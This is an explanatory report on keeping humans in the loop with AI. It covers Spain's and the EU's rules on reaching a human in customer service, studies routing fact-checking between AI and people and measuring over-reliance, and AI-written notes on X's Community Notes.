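Each year, companies must measure their service against the law's standards and hire an accredited outside auditor to check the measurements. Companies below all three size limits can do this every two years if their volume of contacts justifies it. Each measurement must be within 5% of the true value, so if customers wait 200 seconds on average, the company's figure must be between 190 and 210. Companies must publish the documentation of their evaluation system and the audit on their websites.

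This kind of audit checks whether the company measures its service accurately. Unlike a review of sampled chats, it doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the chatbot's answers were right, so a chatbot that promptly gave false answers could pass. The law separately requires companies to record why customers are dissatisfied, but those records won't reveal errors that customers haven't noticed.

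Article 23 of Law 10/2025 treats a breach as a consumer law offence and leaves the penalties to Spain's general consumer code and regional law. Repeat offences increase the penalty, and compensating customers reduces it. The company has to prove that it complied, which makes it easier for a customer to complain about a missing "speak to a person" option.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU can still change it. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

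Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) describes Article 25 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act as a right to reach a human in customer service, free of charge, after the contract is made and where other channels are not effective. Investment services are excluded. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the right as applying when problems arise in an ongoing contract. A phone subscriber could invoke it if a chatbot failed to correct a wrong bill, but someone still choosing a plan could not.

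The right to reach a person depends heavily on who decides that the chatbot was not effective. If the company decides, it could count every chat that ends without a transfer as a success, and customers whose problems were not solved would have no right to reach a person. A simpler test would be whether the customer says the problem remains.

The proposal covers companies that the Spanish law leaves out. It would apply to traders of any size, and size would affect only the penalties, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, representing two-thirds of the EU's population. Consumers, organisations and competitors could also bring their own claims, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital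 Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

The Act might also weaken Spain's right. Legal 500 notes that member states could go further than the regulation only in narrow areas. If access to a person isn't one of them, Spain may have trouble keeping a right that applies from the first message.

Neither Parliament nor the member states had taken a position when the Commission published the proposal. The members of Parliament quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* criticised the rules on addictive design as too weak and did not address human contact.

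### Access to a person and oversight of a decision

In October 2025, before the Commission had published the text of the Digital Fairness Act, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, argued that the Act would duplicate existing rules that already guaranteed human oversight where companies use automation. According to Inside Privacy, however, the Commission's review had found that EU consumers had no right that applied across all sectors to demand human contact when dealing with a chatbot. The existing guarantees cover few of the problems that customers bring to a chatbot.

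Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or a law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The EU's data protection authorities have advised that the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision. Article 22 would not normally cover a chatbot's wrong answer about a delivery date, because it isn't a decision with a significant effect.

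Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, although awareness doesn't guarantee that they will notice errors.

Most support chatbots are not high-risk under the Act. The category covers AI used in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness. A bank's chatbot that assessed loan applicants could be high-risk, but answering questions about orders or refunds isn't on the list. The Act still requires companies to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. The duties for high-risk systems have not begun to apply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028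 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's Law 10/2025, Article 8 | A customer asks for a person, at any point | Answer in real time |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 25 | An existing customer has a problem that other channels don't solve | Provide customer service, free of charge |
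| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with a significant effect | Reconsider the decision if the customer contests it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system is in use | Monitor the system, and override or stop it if necessary |

In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. Like the Spanish law, it would let customers reach a person on request, but the agent would have to be in the United States because the bill is partly meant to keep call centre jobs in the country. Companies would also have to disclose their use of AI.

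### Whether the right is worth its cost

The argument for a legal right is strongest where customers can't easily leave. In the invented support system with a 35% transfer threshold, an unresolved contact cost the company 20, handling by a person cost 5, and people failed in 10% of cases. If the company were instead a water supplier with a local monopoly, and an unresolved contact cost it only 5, the threshold would rise to 110% (10% + 5/5). The company would save money by never transferring anyone, even when the AI was certain to fail, but its customers would lose as much as before. The preamble to the Spanish law similarly describes poor customer service as especially serious in continuing services such as telecoms and utilities.

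The main objection is that people will use the right when they don't need it. In the same invented system, the AI had a 5% chance of failing on each of 600 easy contacts. If 100 of those customers asked for a person straight away, the company's average cost for each of them would rise from 1 to 7, adding 600 in total.

Limiting the right to unresolved problems, as the Commission proposes, would avoid most of this cost. The AI would fail about 30 of the 600 customers. If all 30 noticed and asked for a person, each would cost 7 instead of 20, and the company would save 390, not counting the time lost on the failed attempts. But customers who know from the start that the chatbot can't help would have to let it try, though they could already be in the queue for a person.

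The three-minute standard can cost more than the right itself, especially for a company with few requests. Suppose four customers an hour ask for a person at night, and each conversation takes ten minutes on average. That is 40 minutes of work an hour, but two agents would answer only about 89% of requests within three minutes, according to Erlang C, the usual formula for call centre staffing. The company would need three agents, who would be busy 22% of the time. With 400 requests an hour, it would need about 74 agents, who would be busy 90% of the time. The smaller operation therefore pays for about four times as much staff time per request.

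This is a reason to exempt small companies from a fixed waiting time, as Spain mostly does, or to let them call customers back. Several companies could also share a contractor's agents. Otherwise, agents could use quiet periods to answer emails or audit the chatbot's finished conversations.

Reaching an agent quickly helps little if the agent can't change anything, as Jake Moffatt found when he reached Air Canada's staff. Article 8 of the Spanish law doesn't require the first agent to have the authority to grant a refund. The right to ask for a supervisor helps if the supervisor has more authority. The law also requires the company to resolve complaints within 15 working days, or five days for billing problems, and to give specific reasons when it refuses a claim. These duties may help a customer like Moffatt more than the three-minute standard does, because somebody has to examine the claim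 and explain the refusal.

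## Google DeepMind's fact-verification experiments and a larger follow-up

The best summary of the evidence in 2024 was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). People with AI help did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but an organisation that was free to use the AI by itself would often have done better to leave people out.

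The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule it.

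In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI and again found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with a loss of 0.35 across 171 results. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20.

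In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. Researchers at Google DeepMind divided fact-checking differently. They routed cases by the AI's confidence, and people judged the uncertain ones without seeing the AI's answer.

### How the AI and the raters judged 1,918 sentences

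Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for this task. It broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, selected word-for-word quotations as evidence, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs produced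 the verdict "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. They looked things up online and had no special training in fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual raters on 75.1%, and their majority vote on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote without explaining the difference, but the AI was more accurate by either figure.) Based on the 2024 analysis, one would therefore expect adding people to reduce accuracy.

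### Where the extra accuracy came from

People did better than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. When the AI kept the other 1,638 sentences and people decided these 280, the total rose to 89.3%. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct how:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right | Who decides | Right when combined |
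|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) | AI | 1,513 |
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | People | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) | | 1,713 (89.3%) |

Routing worked because the AI's accuracy fell by 32 points on the 280 sentences, while people's fell by only 11.

The AI alone made 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences, and the AI and human reviewers together made 205. The gain is small in absolute terms, but chance is unlikely to explain it. About 125 of the 205 errors were on sentences where the AI was confident, so no person saw them. Even if reviewers had judged all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

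The raters got through about 25 sentences an hour, so 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take roughly 61 hours, or two hours for each extra sentence the combination got right. A publisher might well spend that time to avoid a libel, but probably not to correct a trivial slip.

The 89.3% may be slightly too high, for two reasons. First, Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, whereas a publisher would have to set it before knowing the answers. The risk of choosing a worse threshold is limited, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Second, the answer key is a human majority vote, so when trained checkers and ordinary raters make the same mistake, the raters are marked right and the AI is marked wrong. The researchers reviewed some of the key's labels and considered them very accurate,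 but such mistakes are most likely on disputed sentences, which are probably more common among the 280.

### Showing raters evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They split their raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, another saw only the AI's search results, and a third saw the results along with the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which presented two versions of the AI's output supporting opposite verdicts.

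Only the search results with selected quotations clearly raised accuracy, from 67.3% for unaided individuals to 73.3%. (A figure in the paper puts the unaided group at 69.3%, which would make the gain smaller.) Search results alone reached 68.7%, and the debate lowered accuracy slightly, to 64.9%. Dividing the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right explains much of the pattern:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
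|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on it, following it whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose about 15 points where the AI was right and fell about 16 where it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, the losses cancelled out most of the gains. Where the AI was wrong, the raters were less accurate than a coin toss.

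Raters who saw only the evidence had no verdict to follow, so they had to read the quotations and decide for themselves. A quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The raw search results contained most of the same information, but they took raters the longest to read and made no measurable difference. The AI seems to have helped by picking out the few passages that mattered.

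The AI's verdict did the most harm when raters saw it with the AI's confidence score, or with its evidence and reasoning. Over-reliance was statistically significant in both cases. When raters saw the verdict alone, their accuracy on the AI's errors also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Every sentence in this set had a low confidence score, but seeing the score did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts.

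The interface warned raters in several places that the AI's output could mislead them, but they still relied on it too much. In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to raters who were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61% to 67%, but it did not reduce overreliance among raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning.

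The case for evidence alone is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with none, and the result for evidence had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a nearly one in five chance of at least one p-value that low. Evidence alone was also not significantly better than most of the other kinds of help. The finding that evidence helped where the AI was right and did no harm where the AI was wrong is more persuasive, because it fits a plausible explanation. But among raters who could earn the bonus, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without it 68.9%, a difference that chance could explain.

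All the kinds of help made people slower, which also matters to an editor who is deciding whether to add them.

### The 91.3% result and the effect of practice

The ten groups had too few ratings per sentence for a reliable majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with more people. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which the paper reports as a significant improvement over 89.3%.

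The comparison isn't fair to the unaided raters, however. The 89.3% came from people doing the task for the first time. The researchers opened the new round to everyone who had taken part before, so many raters already had practice, and the round had no unaided group for comparison. The two extra points could come from the evidence, from practice or from both. The paper mentions practice as a possible reason for the high figure.

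A later round separated the two. It ran four versions at the same time, with raters from the same pool who by then had more experience:

| Round | What raters saw | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing from the AI | 89.3% |
| Evidence round, open to earlier participants | Search results and evidence | 91.3% |
| Later round, practised raters | Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Later round, practised raters | Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
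| Later round, practised raters | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Later round, practised raters | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

With practised raters on both sides of the comparison, evidence added 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Practice therefore probably accounts for much of the rise to 91.3%. The later round also had 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with 5.5 in the first, and smaller panels are usually less accurate. With panels of equal size, practised raters working unaided might have come even closer to 91.3%.

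Practised raters were now less accurate when they were shown everything, including the AI's confidence. Their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for those who worked unaided. People who do the task well alone can lose more accuracy when the AI gives a persuasive wrong answer.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the average unaided rater improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first round and the later one. Practice may explain the improvement, but people who found the task difficult may also have stopped coming back. The distinction may not matter much to a publisher, because its fact-checkers have both practice and a reason to have stayed in the job. The later round is the better guide to what they would gain, and it suggests a simple arrangement in which they check the uncertain claims without seeing the AI's judgment.

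This round also strengthens the case for routing. With the threshold already fixed at 0.62, new human ratings still raised the total above the AI's 87.7%, although the sentences and the AI's answers were the same as before. Using a single practised rater per sentence brought the total to 89.7%, nearly as good as a majority vote. The two hours of work for each extra correct sentence could therefore fall considerably.

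### Opportunity and risk in the follow-up

The DeepMind experiments covered one task and used an AI system from 2024. Rishub Jain, one of the study's two lead authors, has since led two more projects with other researchers, using newer models and a wider range of tasks.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini and more than 420 people on 1,886 questions. Routing some questions to people raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the software couldn't identify those items because the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On one set of short factual questions, the AI was right 98.3% of the time and the human majority 81.7%. The researchers left that set out of the routing test because it had so little room for improvement.

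In the larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets, two of them factual and the others on subjects such as deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Three people rated each item unaided, three others rated it with one kind of AI help, and another three rated it with a second kind. The AI systems were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

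Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and the unaided human majority on 62.5%. To see what the two could achieve together, Shi and colleagues measure two quantities. Opportunity is the share of all items on which people are right and the AI is wrong. Risk is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right. If *H* and *A* are 1 when people and the AI are right and 0 when they are wrong, then

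$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = \Pr(H=0, A=1)$$

The published figures give all four possible outcomes for Sonnet and unaided people:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sending an item to people changes the outcome only when either people or the AI would be right and the other wrong. A perfect router would send people all of the 12.7% of items that only they get right and none of the 15.5% that only the AI gets right, for a total accuracy of 78.0%. Sending everything to people would lower accuracy by 2.8 points compared with using the AI alone. A real router would fall between these extremes. If it sent people half of the first group and a quarter of the second, accuracy would rise by about 6.4 − 3.9, or 2.5 points.

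Many items were hard for both people and the AI, so people were right on only 36.7% of the AI's errors. People could have corrected more if the two had erred independently, because they would have been right on 62.5% of the AI's errors, or 21.7% of all items.

Even the 12.7% overstates what people know that the AI doesn't. Several of the tasks had only two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would correct half of the AI's errors on them. That person would also be wrong on half of the questions the AI got right, and no router could tell which guesses were correct. Shi and colleagues found that a perfect choice between people and either AI would be right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 74.9% for a perfect choice between the two AIs, because the AIs tended to make the same mistakes. This favors a human reviewer over a second AI, but the comparison has the same weakness, since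 random mistakes also make people's answers differ from the AI's.

### Assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors

The first kind of help showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without confidence scores so that raters would not simply take the first. For the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

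People's overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. On items the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. On items the AI got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively.

The candidate answers thus cut the share of items on which people corrected Sonnet's errors from 12.7% to about 7.1%, or from roughly 500 items to 280. The reviewers' accuracy changed by less than a point, so a manager who looked only at that would have concluded that the tool was harmless. But if the AI is going to answer most questions anyway, a reviewer can add value only by correcting its errors.

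These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish random assignment. For the 300 questions in the FACTS dataset, 44 people worked unaided and 30 saw candidate answers, and one group may have been more able or more diligent. But a less able group would normally do worse on every kind of item. The assisted groups did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, as you would expect if they were following it.

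FACTS also shows how much the content of the help matters. On its questions, which require several web searches, people's accuracy fell by 26 points when they saw candidate answers from Sonnet. Sonnet had web search when the researchers measured its own accuracy, but not when it produced the three candidates that raters saw. DeepMind's best version, by contrast, gave people search results without an answer.

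One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a Danish producer. One of three unaided raters found the correct answer, Nicolas Winding Refn. The three raters who received smaller questions from Gemini, with some of the facts filled in, each started from a different person and arrived at a different wrong director. One of them had seen Refn's name in the first round but rejected it because of the second.

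On CulturalBench, the other factual dataset, Gemini had answered 96% of the smaller questions before the rater saw them. Raters therefore mostly reviewed Gemini's answers, although the method is meant to give people the parts that the AI can't do.

### Routing results on factual questions

Shi and colleagues then looked for a routing rule that could achieve some of the potential gain. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, method of adjusting the score, and pairing of people with an AI. For each, they used the rule that did best on the test items, which biases the results in favor of routing. On average, routing still scored 0.3 points below the better of people alone or the AI alone.

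That average covers a wide range. Half of the combinations used assisted raters, whose corrections had already become scarcer. The results for unaided raters on the test items are better, particularly for factual questions:

| Test items | People alone | AI alone | Combined, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, with Sonnet | 80.4% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| FACTS, with Gemini | 80.4% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
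| CulturalBench, with Sonnet | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| CulturalBench, with Gemini | 71.0% | 67.0% | 70.0% |
| All eight datasets, with Sonnet | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| All eight datasets, with Gemini | 64.6% | 64.9% | 65.7% |

With Sonnet, routing produced complementarity on both factual datasets and on the full test set. The overall gain of about one point is close to DeepMind's 1.6, so the two studies' results for routing to unaided people differ less than the average of −0.3 suggests.

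The 5-point gain on FACTS is the largest of these, but it amounts to 12 questions out of 240. Using Gemini alone was also simpler and more accurate (89.2%) than combining Sonnet with a panel of three people (86.2%). Adding people to Gemini made almost no difference. Before hiring reviewers to make up for an AI's weaknesses, a publisher should check whether another AI has the same ones.

The mistake was different on CulturalBench with Gemini, where the router left too many questions to the AI. Routing raised accuracy by 3 points over Gemini alone, but people alone did better than the combination. Reporting only the comparison with Gemini would make routing look like a success.

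The researchers also tried routing questions by subject instead of confidence. They gave a language model written rules about what people and AI are each good at, based on the results of Xu and colleagues. One rule was that questions about named people and places, which anyone can look up, should go to people. The model sent people 98% of the FACTS questions. Accuracy on FACTS was about 4 points lower than for the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On CulturalBench it was about 7 points lower, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Rules of this kind can go out of date when the AI gets better at searching, or fail when the questions change.

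### Why the two studies differ

The choice of tasks explains some of the difference. DeepMind used a realistic sample of what its chatbot told people, and the AI rater was wrong on 12.3% of it. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and dropped several datasets because AI had nearly mastered them. That is sensible for research on how people and AI can combine, since there has to be something left to correct. But the opportunity of 12.7% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for ordinary fact-checking, because it is larger than the entire error rate of DeepMind's AI rater.

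DeepMind also had a better signal of when to ask a person. It calculated confidence from about 33 usable runs per sentence and chose a threshold for the single kind of task it tested. Shi and colleagues ran each model five times and also asked it to state its confidence, then fitted one threshold for each pairing across very different datasets.

The follow-up measured how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones. If one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the three human raters was an even weaker signal, at 64%, so the router often had to choose between the AI and the raters with little information about how reliable either was. DeepMind did not publish the same measure, but its AI's accuracy fell from 92% to 60.5%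 at the threshold, which is a sharp separation.

Better calibration would not necessarily have helped. An AI that is right on 65% of items and gives every answer a confidence of 65% is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use that score to choose which items to pass on. Shi and colleagues adjusted their scores in standard ways, which made them more accurate as probabilities but not consistently better at picking out errors. A company that tests its AI's confidence therefore needs to know how often the AI is wrong above and below the proposed threshold, as well as whether the scores are right on average.

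The size of the human panel can also distort such comparisons. Shi and colleagues noticed that, because of some older data, the unaided group had about seven ratings per question on FACTS and the assisted groups had about three. The extra votes made unaided people look better and reversed the apparent effect of the help, so they removed the older data. They also found that their software had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers on CulturalBench because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which accounted for most of the apparent benefit of splitting the questions up. Errors like these are easily larger than the one or two points that routing adds.

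In both studies, people who saw the AI's answers became worse at correcting its errors. Neither study tested the obvious alternative, showing people only the evidence, under current conditions. Shi and colleagues suggest starting with evidence-only help, or asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice, but they tested neither. A good test would use a current AI with web search and a threshold fixed in advance. It would randomly assign experienced fact-checkers to work with or without the evidence, and separately count how many of the AI's errors each group corrects.

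## Community Notes on X: AI writes corrections and volunteers decide which appear

Community Notes are short corrections that appear under misleading posts on the social media platform X. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but X shows a note to the public only if enough people who usually disagree rate it helpful. This is a form of required approval, with a crowd in place of a single reviewer. Unlike Google DeepMind's raters, the volunteers are unpaid, and X has no answer key to check their ratings against.

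### From a post to a displayed note

A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a note, usually with links to sources. Other volunteers rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. An algorithm combines the ratings. If it finds that raters with different viewpoints agree the note is helpful, the note gets helpful status and appears under the post. Otherwise the note gets not-helpful status or, like most notes, keeps waiting for more ratings.

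AI writers work under tighter rules than people, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the team that runs the programme. A person can write about any post, but an AI writer has to choose from X's feeds of posts where users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes, nearly all of which must have working links and be free of abuse. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes that drew enough ratings to count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Raters see a label on notes written by AI.

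This division of labour follows a 2025 proposal, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, by Li, De and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X. They argued that people and AI should both write notes but only people should rate them, because trust in a note depends on who rates it, not who writes it. AI would produce notes faster and cover posts that no volunteer gets to. The ratings would also train the AI to write notes that people with different views accept. They warned that AI could write persuasive but wrong notes, overwork raters, discourage human writers and make the wording of notes blander.

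X has since begun piloting collaborative notes, in which a language model drafts a note on a flagged post and volunteers both rate the draft and suggest changes to it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies this pilot.

### How the algorithm scores a note

Under a simple majority vote, whichever political side had more raters would decide. X's algorithm tries to separate how good a note is from whom it appeals to. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*, with helpful counting as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0:

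$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generous the rater tends to be, and *i<sub>n</sub>* is how well people like the note in general. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint. The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without X asking about their politics. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

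If a left-leaning rater approves a left-leaning note, the two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. This raises the approval the formula predicts, so the note gets little credit for it. The note term, *i<sub>n</sub>*, measures the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the overall mean is 0.5 and that four equally generous raters vote on a note. Three have a viewpoint of −1 and one has a viewpoint of +1. If the three approve and the fourth doesn't, the formula fits their ratings when

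$$0.5 + i_n - f_n = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0$$

Adding the two equations gives a score of 0, even though 75% of the raters approved. The algorithm attributes all of the approval to the note's viewpoint.

| Invented note | Three left-leaning raters | Right-leaning rater | Approval | Note's viewpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 75% | −0.50 | 0 |
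| Liked on both sides | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 75% | +0.17 | 0.33 |
| Liked by everyone | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

X's published rules have long set the threshold for helpful status at 0.40, and a displayed note loses that status if its score falls below 0.39. X sometimes revises the algorithm, so these numbers can change. Only the third note would pass the 0.40 threshold, and in practice a note also needs about ten ratings.

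The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, more strongly when a note has few ratings. If the pull has the same weight as three neutral ratings, a note that would otherwise score 0.45 scores 0.396 after 22 ratings and 0.425 after 51. X would display the note only in the second case, although it is equally good in both.

### Why two studies disagree about AI notes

Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, counted 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation. AI wrote 7.4% of them. Raters found 18.0% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 8.9% of the human notes.

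Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the opposite in the raw figures. They ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

| Study | AI notes with helpful status | Human notes with helpful status | Which human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell | 18.0% | 8.9% | All human notes, on any post |
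| Li and Bakker | 13.07% | 18.02% | Only those on posts their AI writer covered |

The biggest difference is in the human notes. Users had already flagged every post in the second study as possibly misleading, so these posts probably had an audience and needed a correction. Many of Purnell's human notes were on posts that few people saw. In his count, 79.5% of human notes and 71.5% of AI notes still had no verdict.

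AI writers can also submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes classify the post as not misleading. Even if none of those human notes reached helpful status, excluding them would raise the human rate only to about 10.9%, so this difference in rules explains little of the gap.

Purnell also reports that, among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of those written by AI and 68.5% of those written by people succeeded. This measure doesn't count unrated notes as failures, but it also excludes polarising notes that the algorithm holds back. The notes that reach a verdict also aren't a random sample of what each group writes.

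In Li and Bakker's comparison, the AI writer had a timing disadvantage because X gave it access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with fewer ratings.

The researchers adjusted for this in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings instead of final statuses. Politically central raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, which averaged 0.785. Second, they recalculated the notes' scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. AI notes also reached helpful status slightly more often in this smaller sample (2.40% compared with 1.89%), but that difference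 could be due to chance.

Raters' preference for the AI notes was modest. People who rated an AI note and a human note on the same post gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% of comparisons and the human note higher in 13.2%. The AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among central and left-leaning raters but about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Because the algorithm rewards agreement across viewpoints, extra approval from one side raises a note's score less than the average advantage suggests.

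These results describe one AI writer, which used Grok-4-fast for research and GPT-5-mini for writing. Li and Bakker leave the comparison of all AI writers to a descriptive study by Gong and Wu. The two Community Notes studies are compatible. AI notes do better than the average human note on X, but people who write about the same widely flagged posts as the AI do far better than that average, partly because they write their notes first.

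### X's account of its own AI writer

AI's share of the notes has grown quickly since then. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. By June, X's own system, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of helpful notes by itself, according to Miller and colleagues. These researchers are assessing their employer's product, although X has published the system's code and the algorithm that scores notes.

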